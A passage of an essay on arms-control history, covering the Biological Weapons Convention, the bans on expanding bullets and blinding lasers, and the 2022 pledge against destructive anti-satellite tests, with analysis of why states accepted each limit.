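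The National Security Council met the next day. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the programme as a bargain at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He said Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days but would need two or three years to reopen once closed. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought biological weapons were a poor means of retaliation because an attack might take two weeks to make anyone ill. Wheeler then admitted that the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about gas. Laird later said that biological weapons had no deterrent value.

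The minutes record nobody making Meselson's argument about cheap weapons, and Kissinger's memo did not use it against the germ programme. The options paper raised the spread of weapons only in connection with tear gas, whose use in Vietnam might weaken the barriers against chemical arms. Meselson, however, told John Rezek of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the case put to Nixon was that the United States had more reliable weapons and that a germ programme would undercut efforts to keep germ weapons from states with no other means of mass killing. He may be remembering the papers he gave Kissinger. But he devised the argument and is also the main witness to its influence, whereas the minutes suggest that the Americans gave up the weapon because they did not need it. The decision still fits self-interest, but more as the disposal of an unwanted weapon than as a move against poorer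 rivals.

### Why germs went and gas stayed

The same review covered other weapons that the public found just as objectionable, so it offers a rough test of the rival explanations.

| Weapon | What officials thought of it | What Nixon did |
|---|---|---|
| Germs | Laird saw no deterrent value; the Joint Chiefs saw a cheap hedge | Gave up use and stocks |
| Toxins | The Joint Chiefs thought one incapacitating toxin worth more research | Gave up use and stocks |
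| Lethal gas | Most wanted it to deter a Soviet gas attack | Kept stocks for retaliation only |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Troops were using both in Vietnam | Kept the option of first use |

Nixon gave up biological weapons, the ones his forces needed least. The Vietnam War explains why the review took place in 1969 but not its result, because protesters objected most to the tear gas and herbicides that Nixon kept. Time's *Banning the Germs* described chemical and biological agents together as among the most repugnant weapons in the arsenal, so if revulsion had been decisive, Nixon would have given up gas too. Revulsion had also done little to stop the biological programme during the previous 25 years.

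But public feeling did matter. On the eve of the council meeting, Laird told Kissinger that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone", and at the meeting Nixon called public relations very important. The day after his announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this.

Nixon's decision on toxins shows that concern for reputation could lead a state to give up a weapon it valued little. Toxins could be classed as either chemical or biological weapons, so Nixon had to decide separately whether his renunciation covered them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Kissinger proposed allowing only those made by chemical synthesis. Meselson's paper quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson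 that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part of the paper that had mattered to Nixon, and that nobody much cared about toxins anyway. The story comes from Meselson alone, in Statecraft, but it fits the low value the military placed on most toxins.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, saying that mankind already held too many of "the seeds of its own destruction". The same day, Kissinger told the departments in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* that the United States would destroy its germ stocks, limit itself to defensive research and support the principles of a British draft treaty. Meselson (1969) wrote to Nixon the next day that he hoped American leadership would lead all other nations to make similar renunciations.

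A treaty on biological weapons came quickly because Moscow agreed to narrow its scope. In 1969 the Soviet Union was proposing to ban chemical and biological weapons together, and Secretary of State William Rogers discussed the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Washington wanted to keep its chemical weapons, so it preferred a treaty on biological weapons alone. Moscow accepted that in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

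The convention lets members hold germs for medicine, protection and other peaceful purposes, so whether a member is violating it depends partly on quantity and intent. It has no inspectors. In 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that nobody in the government wanted to accept the British draft as it stood, and listed its lack of on-site checks among the problems. The United States signed the convention in 1972 even though it still had no such checks.

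In the notation of the previous section, a state should accept a limit when r × D exceeds U + M. The United States had already destroyed its biological weapons, so U was close to zero, and M was zero because the convention required no inspections. Almost any reduction in other countries' biological weapons would have justified signing, so American acceptance is weak evidence that the convention could restrain a state that still wanted them.

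### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union did want biological weapons. Like the United States and Britain, it was a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention, meaning it kept the official text. In the years after it signed, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that hid a weapons programme. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax and smallpox in large quantities.

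In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. When the Carter administration questioned Moscow about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible during the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed that these locations formed a narrow strip downwind from the plant.

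The wider programme came to light through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments privately confronted Soviet leaders the following year. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with both countries, but the visits ended within a few years, and Western experts never got inside Russia's military germ laboratories.

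This weakens the claim that states abandon germ weapons because they are useless. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so the argument that other weapons already deterred an attack applied to it as well as to the United States. Nixon's advisers were therefore judging what the United States needed, not discovering that germ weapons were useless to every state. Soviet officials could judge differently, partly because leading Soviet biologists wanted research money that the military could supply.

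Soviet suspicion of the United States also played a part. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks that such revelations, together with defensive research that looked much like offensive research, led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States had never ended its weapons programme. Even if sincere, that suspicion cannot explain why the Soviet programme began, since the Soviet Union was already expanding it before the inquiry.

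The United States did not resume making germ weapons when it learned of the Soviet violation. Rivals usually keep to the laws of war because they fear retaliation, but here one side cheated for almost two decades and the other still complied. The weapons' low military value would easily explain American compliance, and so would a settled norm against them. The secrecy of the Soviet programme suggests that Moscow expected exposure to do the Soviet Union some harm, but not enough to make it end the programme.

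The evidence on Meselson's worry about poorer states is mixed. He told Rezek that no state lacking other strategic weapons had come to rely on germs as its deterrent. But Iraq at least came close, filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. Most governments that could have afforded such weapons did not build them, perhaps because they too found the weapons hard to use.

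### The protocol of 2001

The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded the convention's members to begin negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would add declarations and visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and refused to support further work on it. According to Wampler, the administration argued that the protocol could not reliably detect cheating, would expose American biodefence work, and would put confidential business information at risk.

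All three reasons fit the condition. If visits would rarely catch a cheat, r would rise only a little, while M would rise from zero to a large value. Even an honest country with no interest in the banned weapon could reasonably refuse on those terms.

The true size of M is less clear. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says opposed factory visits without consulting its members. Roy Vagelos, a former head of Merck, told him that the company would have welcomed verification because its secrets lay in research and clinical trials rather than in production. This is one executive's opinion, reported secondhand. But the American chemical industry had helped to design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the problem of commercial secrecy could be overcome.

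The defence secrets were probably the harder ones. In September 2001, *New York Times* reporters disclosed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials regarded both projects as defensive because they were meant to show what an enemy could do. The US government would have struggled to explain them to foreign visitors without looking like a violator.

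*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to "major powers" in general. The United States refused openly, but China and several other states also had objections to the draft. The US refusal spared them from deciding whether to accept inspectors.

### The convention in 2026

Almost every state now belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. The convention has unusually little oversight for a treaty on weapons of mass destruction, though not for arms control as a whole. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight.

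Disputes over compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention remain unresolved. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

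A working group of member states has been looking for ways to strengthen the convention since 2023. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance. The offer was unexpected because the United States had stopped the 2001 protocol. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, but warned that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop.

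This may change the calculation that made the convention easy to sign. If more groups and governments can make germ weapons, D rises for every major power, and a stronger ban becomes worth more. But inspectors looking for a small laboratory would have to search almost everywhere, so M would rise too.

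## Why were expanding bullets and blinding lasers banned?

Expanding bullets and blinding lasers look like better tests of restraint than the germ weapons Nixon gave up, which his commanders hardly wanted, because a leading power was making each weapon when other governments proposed banning it. British troops were firing expanding bullets in 1898, a year before the vote at The Hague. The US Army ordered its first production batch of a rifle-mounted blinding laser in August 1995, less than four weeks before the conference that banned such weapons. Britain voted against the bullet ban and the United States has never joined it, although both bans have a reputation as proof that strong states will limit themselves.

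### Exploding bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it struck something hard, so that marksmen could blow up enemy ammunition wagons. Later versions also exploded on hitting a man or a horse, and several other European armies developed their own. The Russian government feared that soldiers would fire them at one another, and in May 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed an international ban. Lawyers of the time generally held that an ordinary bullet already put a man out of the fight, so an explosion inside his body would add to his suffering for no military gain. Russia may also have hoped to avoid the cost of another round of rearmament.

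The Declaration of St Petersburg followed later that year. It forbids exploding or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams, a limit that leaves artillery shells legal, and its preamble states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. Prussia wanted to examine other new weapons as well, but Britain resisted. British officials reasoned that any limit on applying science to war would weaken Britain more than its rivals, because its army was smaller than any other great power's, while no country surpassed its factories, inventors and wealth.

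This complaint about unequal effect came sixty years before Churchill's fable. Britain accepted a ban on one minor weapon, and only after its delegate added a clause limiting the ban to wars between the parties. It kept the right to fire exploding bullets at most of its enemies in Asia and Africa, whose rulers had not signed.

### The bullet from Dum Dum

By the 1890s European armies had switched to small, fast bullets with a full metal jacket, a hard envelope around a lead core. A jacketed bullet tends to keep its shape and may pass straight through a body, leaving a narrow channel. An expanding bullet has bare or hollow lead at the tip, so it flattens into a mushroom shape when it hits flesh. The wider bullet slows down sooner and tears a larger cavity near the point of entry. It may also shed pieces of lead and jacket, which cause complications later.

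Expanding bullets had the advantage of stopping a man more quickly. After the Chitral campaign of 1895, on the north-west frontier of British India, veterans complained that the bullets from their new Lee-Metford rifles did not stop charging men. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a bullet with an exposed tip, and Woolwich in England made its own expanding versions. British forces used expanding bullets on the frontier and then in the Sudan in 1898. The severity of the wounds in the Sudan caused a public outcry in Europe.

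The Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed a ban on expanding bullets at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Supporters relied on experiments by Paul von Bruns, a surgeon in Tübingen, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. British doctors objected that he had used soft-nosed German bullets, not the British bullet made at Dum Dum. They added that every modern rifle bullet could make terrible wounds at close range.

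Major General Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, defended expanding bullets by pointing to colonial war. He said a "civilised" soldier hit by a small bullet would lie down and wait for a stretcher, but a "fanatical barbarian" would keep running and might cut off your head. A Russian delegate called the distinction contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The Dutch delegate was asking Britain to give up something the Netherlands did not need. He said his country's troops had been satisfied with fully jacketed bullets in their own colonial wars because these went through the stockades the enemy sheltered behind.

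According to the Small Arms Defense Journal, the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected for a different reason. He wanted the conference to forbid bullets designed to cause superfluous injury, whatever their construction. Other delegates feared that every army would interpret such a rule in its own favour, so they kept to a specific text. It passed 22 to 2, with Britain and the United States against. Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013) reprints an American editorial of the time that called the delegates hypocrites and cited a claim that Russia's newest rifle bullet made worse wounds.

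The declaration forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Its examples are bullets whose hard envelope does not cover the whole core or has cuts in it. This fairly describes the British ammunition, but not that of any other great power.

Ardagh's colonial argument is weak because the declaration, like the rule of 1868, binds its parties only in wars with each other and lapses if a state outside the agreement joins either side. Britain could have signed and gone on using the bullets in Afghanistan and the Sudan. The historian Scott Keefer concludes in *Explosive Missals* (2014) that Britain used the colonial case to hide its wish to fire such bullets in a European war. Ardagh's own account supports this, since he wrote that he would have accepted such a limited ban if he had not doubted whether the standard English bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". British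 ministers may also have worried that a European ban would discredit their use of the bullets in colonial wars, even though the declaration would still have allowed it.

### Britain joins and the United States does not

Britain went back to ordinary bullets during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, and hardly any British newspaper defended expanding ones during the war. On 30 August 1907 the British minister at The Hague notified the Dutch government that Britain accepted the declaration (UK Foreign Office, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). By then the army had dropped its plans to use expanding bullets in combat, and a new Liberal government wanted to appear to support arms control. The army's delegates still advised joining only if everyone else did, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets stopped men better than their own.

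Britain therefore gave up a weapon that had lost much, but not all, of its value. Ordinary bullets were also becoming more destructive. In 1914 the surgeon W. F. Stevenson noted that Germany's new pointed bullet, which was legal, tumbled inside the body at the slightest resistance and did severe damage.

The declaration has 59 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets*, and the United States is still not among them. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual maintains Crozier's position that an expanding bullet is unlawful only if it is designed to cause superfluous injury. The Defense and State Departments reviewed the question in 2013 and again denied that the ban binds countries that have not joined the declaration as customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does, and the statute of the International Criminal Court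 makes using such bullets a war crime.

Most armies today issue fully jacketed rifle bullets. Many police forces carry expanding ones, which are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. The 1899 declaration allows this because it bans expanding bullets only in war. The US Army has also moved slightly toward expanding bullets, and has had a hollow-point round for its new service pistol since 2017.

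In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (2003), Robin Coupland and Dominique Loye of the ICRC write that the declaration has been effective for more than a century. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, finds it fragile because many colonial powers argued that it applied only among Europeans. Both judgements can be right, because armies mostly followed the rule when fighting each other, which is all the text required.

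### Dazzling and blinding

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina. A weak beam dazzles the eye for a few seconds or minutes without harming it, while a stronger one permanently burns the retina. The same device can do either, depending on its power, the length of exposure and the distance. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, pointed out that any laser able to blind temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a closer one (Doswald-Beck (1996), *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the fullest account of the talks). Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by gathering more of the beam.

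Armies had used lasers for years to measure distances and guide bombs. Some also wanted to aim lasers at the enemy's optics, which in practice often meant aiming at the person looking through them. By one estimate in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without bringing one fully into service. It sent two models to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops did not use them.

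The most advanced project was the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army called it a device for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, and also stated that the beam could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. If an enemy soldier was using binoculars, the beam would pass through the glass without damaging it and enter his eyes. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of them, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

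Other countries, including Russia, China, France, Britain, Germany and Israel, reportedly had research programmes too. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at a fair in the Philippines. Doswald-Beck quotes the sales leaflet, which listed among the weapon's main uses "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant".

### The campaign and the Pentagon's reversal

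Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on what the lasers would do to people. Experts at one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch later answered that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had just blinded. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed men blinded by gas in the First World War.

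At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 states spoke in favor of a new protocol to the CCW, which works by consensus. Only the United States opposed having one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any arguable humanitarian benefit (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in support of a ban. The Army signed its production contract on 31 August. The next day, after a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, Perry announced that the department now prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations.

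The phrase "unenhanced vision" left out anyone looking through binoculars or a gunsight, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's staff had worded the policy to save every existing programme. But in October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser as well. Officials gave three reasons:

- Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that the weapons met "no ascertainable military requirements".
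- The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that the rifle laser was of little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that its carrier could take nothing else, as The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported.
- Bacon also spoke of an opportunity to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon".

### The protocol of 1995

Delegates in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995. It forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, a phrase taken from Perry's policy. Delegates had disagreed about what the phrase meant. The Americans said it covered weapons that had blinding as one of several functions, while the French thought it covered only weapons whose sole function was blinding. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American reading into the text, which covers lasers meant to blind "as their sole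 combat function or as one of their combat functions".

Britain and the United States worried that a soldier whose laser rangefinder blinded someone might be charged with a war crime. The protocol therefore makes states responsible for taking all feasible precautions against blinding people, and it exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that this could not excuse firing at a man with binoculars, because blinding him would be deliberate, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

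Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, and the proposal failed. Austria secured a ban on transfers by arguing that a member might otherwise supply a state outside the protocol. The protocol has no inspections or complaints procedure, so governments gave up almost no secrecy by joining.

China had given no opinion before the conference. Once there, it criticised a German draft as too weak, because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. By 1996 there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale.

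France and China joined the protocol in 1998, and Britain and Russia in 1999. President Clinton promised that the United States would comply before ratifying, but it did not ratify until January 2009, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. The United Nations lists 109 parties.

### What the ban leaves legal

The protocol still lets its members make and store blinding lasers. It also lets them dazzle people, destroy cameras and sensors, and burn an enemy to death with a more powerful beam. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post at Just Security, calls this an anomaly and disputes the medical case for the ban because treatments for blindness keep improving. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that some of the cancelled American projects seemed to return as dazzlers whose power to blind was less obvious.

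In 2015, Rebecca Crootof found that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The second claim may be too strong, because in the 1990s an American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War, which predated the protocol.

Several governments have since accused others of pointing lasers at their crews. In 2018 the United States protested that Chinese personnel had aimed military-grade lasers at its aircraft near Djibouti, causing minor eye injuries to two pilots, as described in The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. The Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors, and Britain said in 2025 that a Russian vessel had directed lasers at its pilots. All of these incidents happened in peacetime,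 and nobody reported permanent blindness. None proves a breach, and the protocol gives an accuser little help, because the accuser would have to establish what another country's laser was designed to do.

### A model for banning autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the blinding laser ban as a model because it came before the weapon was in general use. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, argues that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offend the public conscience, threaten civilians and would spread to governments and groups that ignore the law. In 1995 states feared that a ban would hamper useful lasers, but it did not. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and laser-guided bombs, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

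The memorandum also appeals to the interests of rich countries. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected the advanced armies' monopoly on blinding lasers to last 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this expectation helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The source it cites shows that the experts made the argument but does not show that any defence ministry acted on it.

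Crootof argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that states could give up blinding lasers because they knew exactly what they were losing and could do without it. Dazzlers often achieve the same purpose, and lasers remained available for all other uses. The ban was also narrow enough for weapons designers to understand. By contrast, autonomous weapons can react faster than people and work where people would die, so nothing else fully replaces them. Governments cannot agree where an ordinary automated system ends and an autonomous weapon begins, and outsiders can hardly tell from a machine's behaviour whether a human chose the target. Of the conditions she thinks favour a ban, Crootof finds only public campaigning in place for autonomous weapons.

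The memorandum concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is all the more urgent. Crootof objects that a weapon's importance also makes states less willing to give it up. Human Rights Watch shows why a ban might be desirable, but that does not settle her question of whether the states that matter would accept one. The argument about short monopolies is a better reply. If an advanced army expects its rivals to catch up soon, then the more important a weapon is, the more the army would lose by giving it up, but also the more it would suffer from an enemy who had it.

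The laser ban was less pre-emptive than its admirers suggest. By 1995 the Americans had working prototypes and a Chinese company had a sales leaflet for a blinding laser. Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign, because ministries stopped treating the danger as remote. Crootof herself favours a framework treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

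### Whose interests did the two bans serve?

The ban's unequal effect explains the Hague vote fairly well, though the burden fell on the strong state, Britain. The best evidence is a similar proposal that failed at a conference in Brussels in 1874. Sweden proposed extending the 1868 ban to soft lead bullets, which also flatten in the body, but the Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used them and that replacing them would cost too much. By 1899 those armies had changed their bullets for other reasons, so a ban would burden only Britain, and nearly everyone voted for it. Russia had already drafted the Hague conference's agenda partly to isolate Britain. Newspaper outrage over the Sudan was also new since 1874, so the comparison does not rule out a moral motive.

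Of the five self-interested reasons, the one that fits the continental states is limiting a weapon they did not want. Both that reason and concern for its standing apply to Britain in 1907. The expanding bullet was the opposite of a weapon of the weak, since Europeans fired it from rifles at men who often carried spears. No one expected it to cause a disaster for all sides. Delegates mostly spoke about cruelty, and the suspicion that they were really aiming at Britain comes largely from British writers.

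Lodal's and Bacon's comments on military value are weak evidence that the laser weapons were unwanted, because officials who have just cancelled a project have good reason to call it useless. According to Arkin, the Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all drawn up formal requirements for small laser weapons by 1992, so Lodal was overruling the services when he said that no requirement existed. The lasers had not become heavier or less useful between January and September 1995, but Congress and the public now knew about them, and a Chinese company was selling one. Concern for standing therefore has to explain at least the timing.

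Bacon's remark about proliferation supports the idea that Washington feared blinding lasers would help weaker enemies. The ICRC predicted that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and a poorer enemy could have used them against American troops, who depend heavily on optical sights. But a government that was mainly worried about cheap lasers should have wanted a ban on making them, and the protocol does not include one. The United States was also not trying to preserve a lead, since it cancelled the most advanced part of its programme, which was the largest known.

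A moral norm may also have contributed. The rifle laser's official purpose was to attack optics, and Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that a ban on lasers intended solely to blind would not affect it. The Pentagon could have defended the project under the wording it was proposing in Vienna, but it cancelled the project.

China's reasons are much harder to judge. Within about six months, China went from marketing a blinding laser to demanding stricter wording in the protocol, and in public its delegate said only that the protocol would make war less cruel. Russia supported a ban as early as 1994, although it had reportedly researched such lasers itself. Neither government has published records of internal debate like those that make it possible to reconstruct the American decision.

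## Why did leading states back limits on anti-satellite tests and the spread of nuclear weapons?

Limits on anti-satellite tests and the spread of nuclear weapons let leading states keep the weapons they have already developed, whereas the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers took weapons from the countries that had got furthest with them. A government that has finished testing a weapon can propose that nobody test it again, and a government with nuclear weapons can propose that nobody else build them. The proposer gives up little and prevents the states behind it from catching up.

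### How a missile test fills an orbit with debris

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile launches from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite without entering orbit. Satellites in low orbit move at more than seven kilometres a second. If the missile and satellite meet at eight kilometres a second, each kilogram of the interceptor carries ½ × 8,000² joules, or 32 megajoules. That is more than seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT, so the missile needs no explosive warhead.

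When an interceptor hits a satellite, both shatter, and much of the satellite's wreckage stays in orbit. The collision throws fragments into higher and lower orbits, and they gradually spread into a shell around the Earth. A marble-sized piece can disable a working satellite, but ground radars mostly track only pieces larger than about ten centimetres, so published counts leave out most of the fragments.

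How long the debris lasts depends mainly on the height of the collision, because traces of air slow the fragments until they fall. At lower altitudes this may take decades, months or only days, according to the OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy*.

Four countries have destroyed satellites with anti-satellite missiles. The United States did it first, in September 1985, with a missile launched from a fighter aircraft. The Chinese and Russian counts below are from *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025), a brief by the Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space security.

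| Test | Approximate height | Trackable pieces | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | Over 3,500 | Over 2,500 still in orbit 18 years later |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 | All fell within about two years |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | One left by April 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | Over 1,800 | The International Space Station had to dodge some in June 2022 |

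The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all countries' anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit. The Chinese test probably produced about nine in ten of the pieces still in orbit.

The US government described the 2008 interception as a safety measure, because a failing spy satellite was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. But the missile was an ordinary naval missile-defence interceptor. *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Brett, 2026) points out that the operation showed the United States could use a weapon already in service against satellites in low orbit.

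### The pledge of April 2022

Russia's test endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Five months later, on 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to promise the same. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) justified this partly by the danger to every country's satellites and astronauts. It also cited American interests in national security, science and the space economy.

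Canada made the same pledge in May, and Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France followed by the end of the year. By January 2025, 37 countries had done so, none of which had ever destroyed a satellite. China, India and Russia, the only other countries that had destroyed one, had not made the pledge.

The United States also took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment (voting record for *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, UN General Assembly, 2022). Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia and the Central African Republic were among the opponents, and India abstained. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022) reported after an earlier committee vote that the resolution is not legally binding. The American commitment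 is therefore the government's own policy, the lowest of the five levels of uptake, and the resolution adds only other governments' approval.

### What the pledge permits

A country that makes the pledge may still build and keep anti-satellite missiles and, as the Secure World Foundation's brief points out, even fire them in a war. It may also test them against simulated targets, which creates no debris in orbit, as Panda and Silverstein (2022) note in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*. Russia tested its Nudol missile this way several times before it hit a real satellite. The United States continues to test its missile-defence interceptors against ballistic missiles.

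The promise does not cover jamming, hacking, lasers or satellites that manoeuvre close to other satellites, and militaries use some of these methods. The foundation's 2026 report found that militaries in current wars were using only non-destructive means against satellites, and that jamming in Iran had increased sharply.

### Why it cost Washington little

The pledge mostly made official what the United States had practised since 2008, according to Panda and Silverstein. Washington had declared no plan for a dedicated missile of this type since the Cold War. They also doubt that it would want one, because the victim would know at once who had fired, the damage would be permanent, and nobody could control the debris. Destroying one satellite also achieves less now that many networks have hundreds or thousands.

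The armed forces had already come to the same view. In July 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had told them to limit long-lived debris, and the Secure World Foundation says that the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge. So in the condition r × D > U + M, U was close to zero. The potential harm, D, was unusually large for the United States, because its companies operated more than half of the world's working satellites in 2022 and its forces rely on satellites everywhere. M was also low, because radars in many countries can detect a new cloud of debris and trace the launch. American officials said that others could verify the commitment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

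The pledge also improved American standing. For years Russia and China had offered a draft treaty on weapons in space, while the United States voted no and offered no proposal of its own. Victoria Samson and Brian Weeden, in the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, write that the 2022 vote put Russia and China on the losing side for once. An official told Breaking Defense that many developing countries that usually distrust American proposals supported this one.

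Washington gave up only peacetime anti-satellite tests, which it no longer needed. Harris called the tests reckless, and there is no reason to doubt that she meant it. But if concern about debris had determined the policy, Washington would have renounced wartime use too, since a missile fired in war scatters the same fragments.

### Why Moscow and Beijing refused

In October 2022, Russia, China and five other governments called the proposed commitment against anti-satellite tests a step in the right direction but insufficient, and complained of "significant omissions" (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2022). The complaint was reasonable, because a country with a proven missile could sign and keep it while denying newcomers the chance to prove that theirs worked. The Secure World Foundation supports the pledge partly because it hopes fewer countries will test.

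Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. The United States says nobody could verify it, and Samson and Weeden also consider the draft weak. Each side's proposal leaves most of its own weapons unrestricted. According to Panda and Silverstein, Russia and China do not acknowledge ground-launched missiles as space weapons. The American pledge does not cover the orbiting interceptors that the United States may want for missile defence.

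The two proposals have won about equal support. Russia promised in 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space, and 37 countries had made that pledge by October 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). But Russia's record is no better than America's, since the Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons into orbit between 1963 and 1982.

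The missile is also worth more to China than to the United States. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) traces an operational Chinese weapon back to the 2007 test and judges that Chinese forces probably see attacks on satellites as a way to deter or counter American intervention in a regional war. But a test ban would not take that weapon away, so China's refusal may have had more to do with bargaining, since agreeing would have meant making a concession without getting any limit on weapons in orbit. Panda and Silverstein expected China to become more cautious about debris as it launched more satellites.

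### The pledge in 2026

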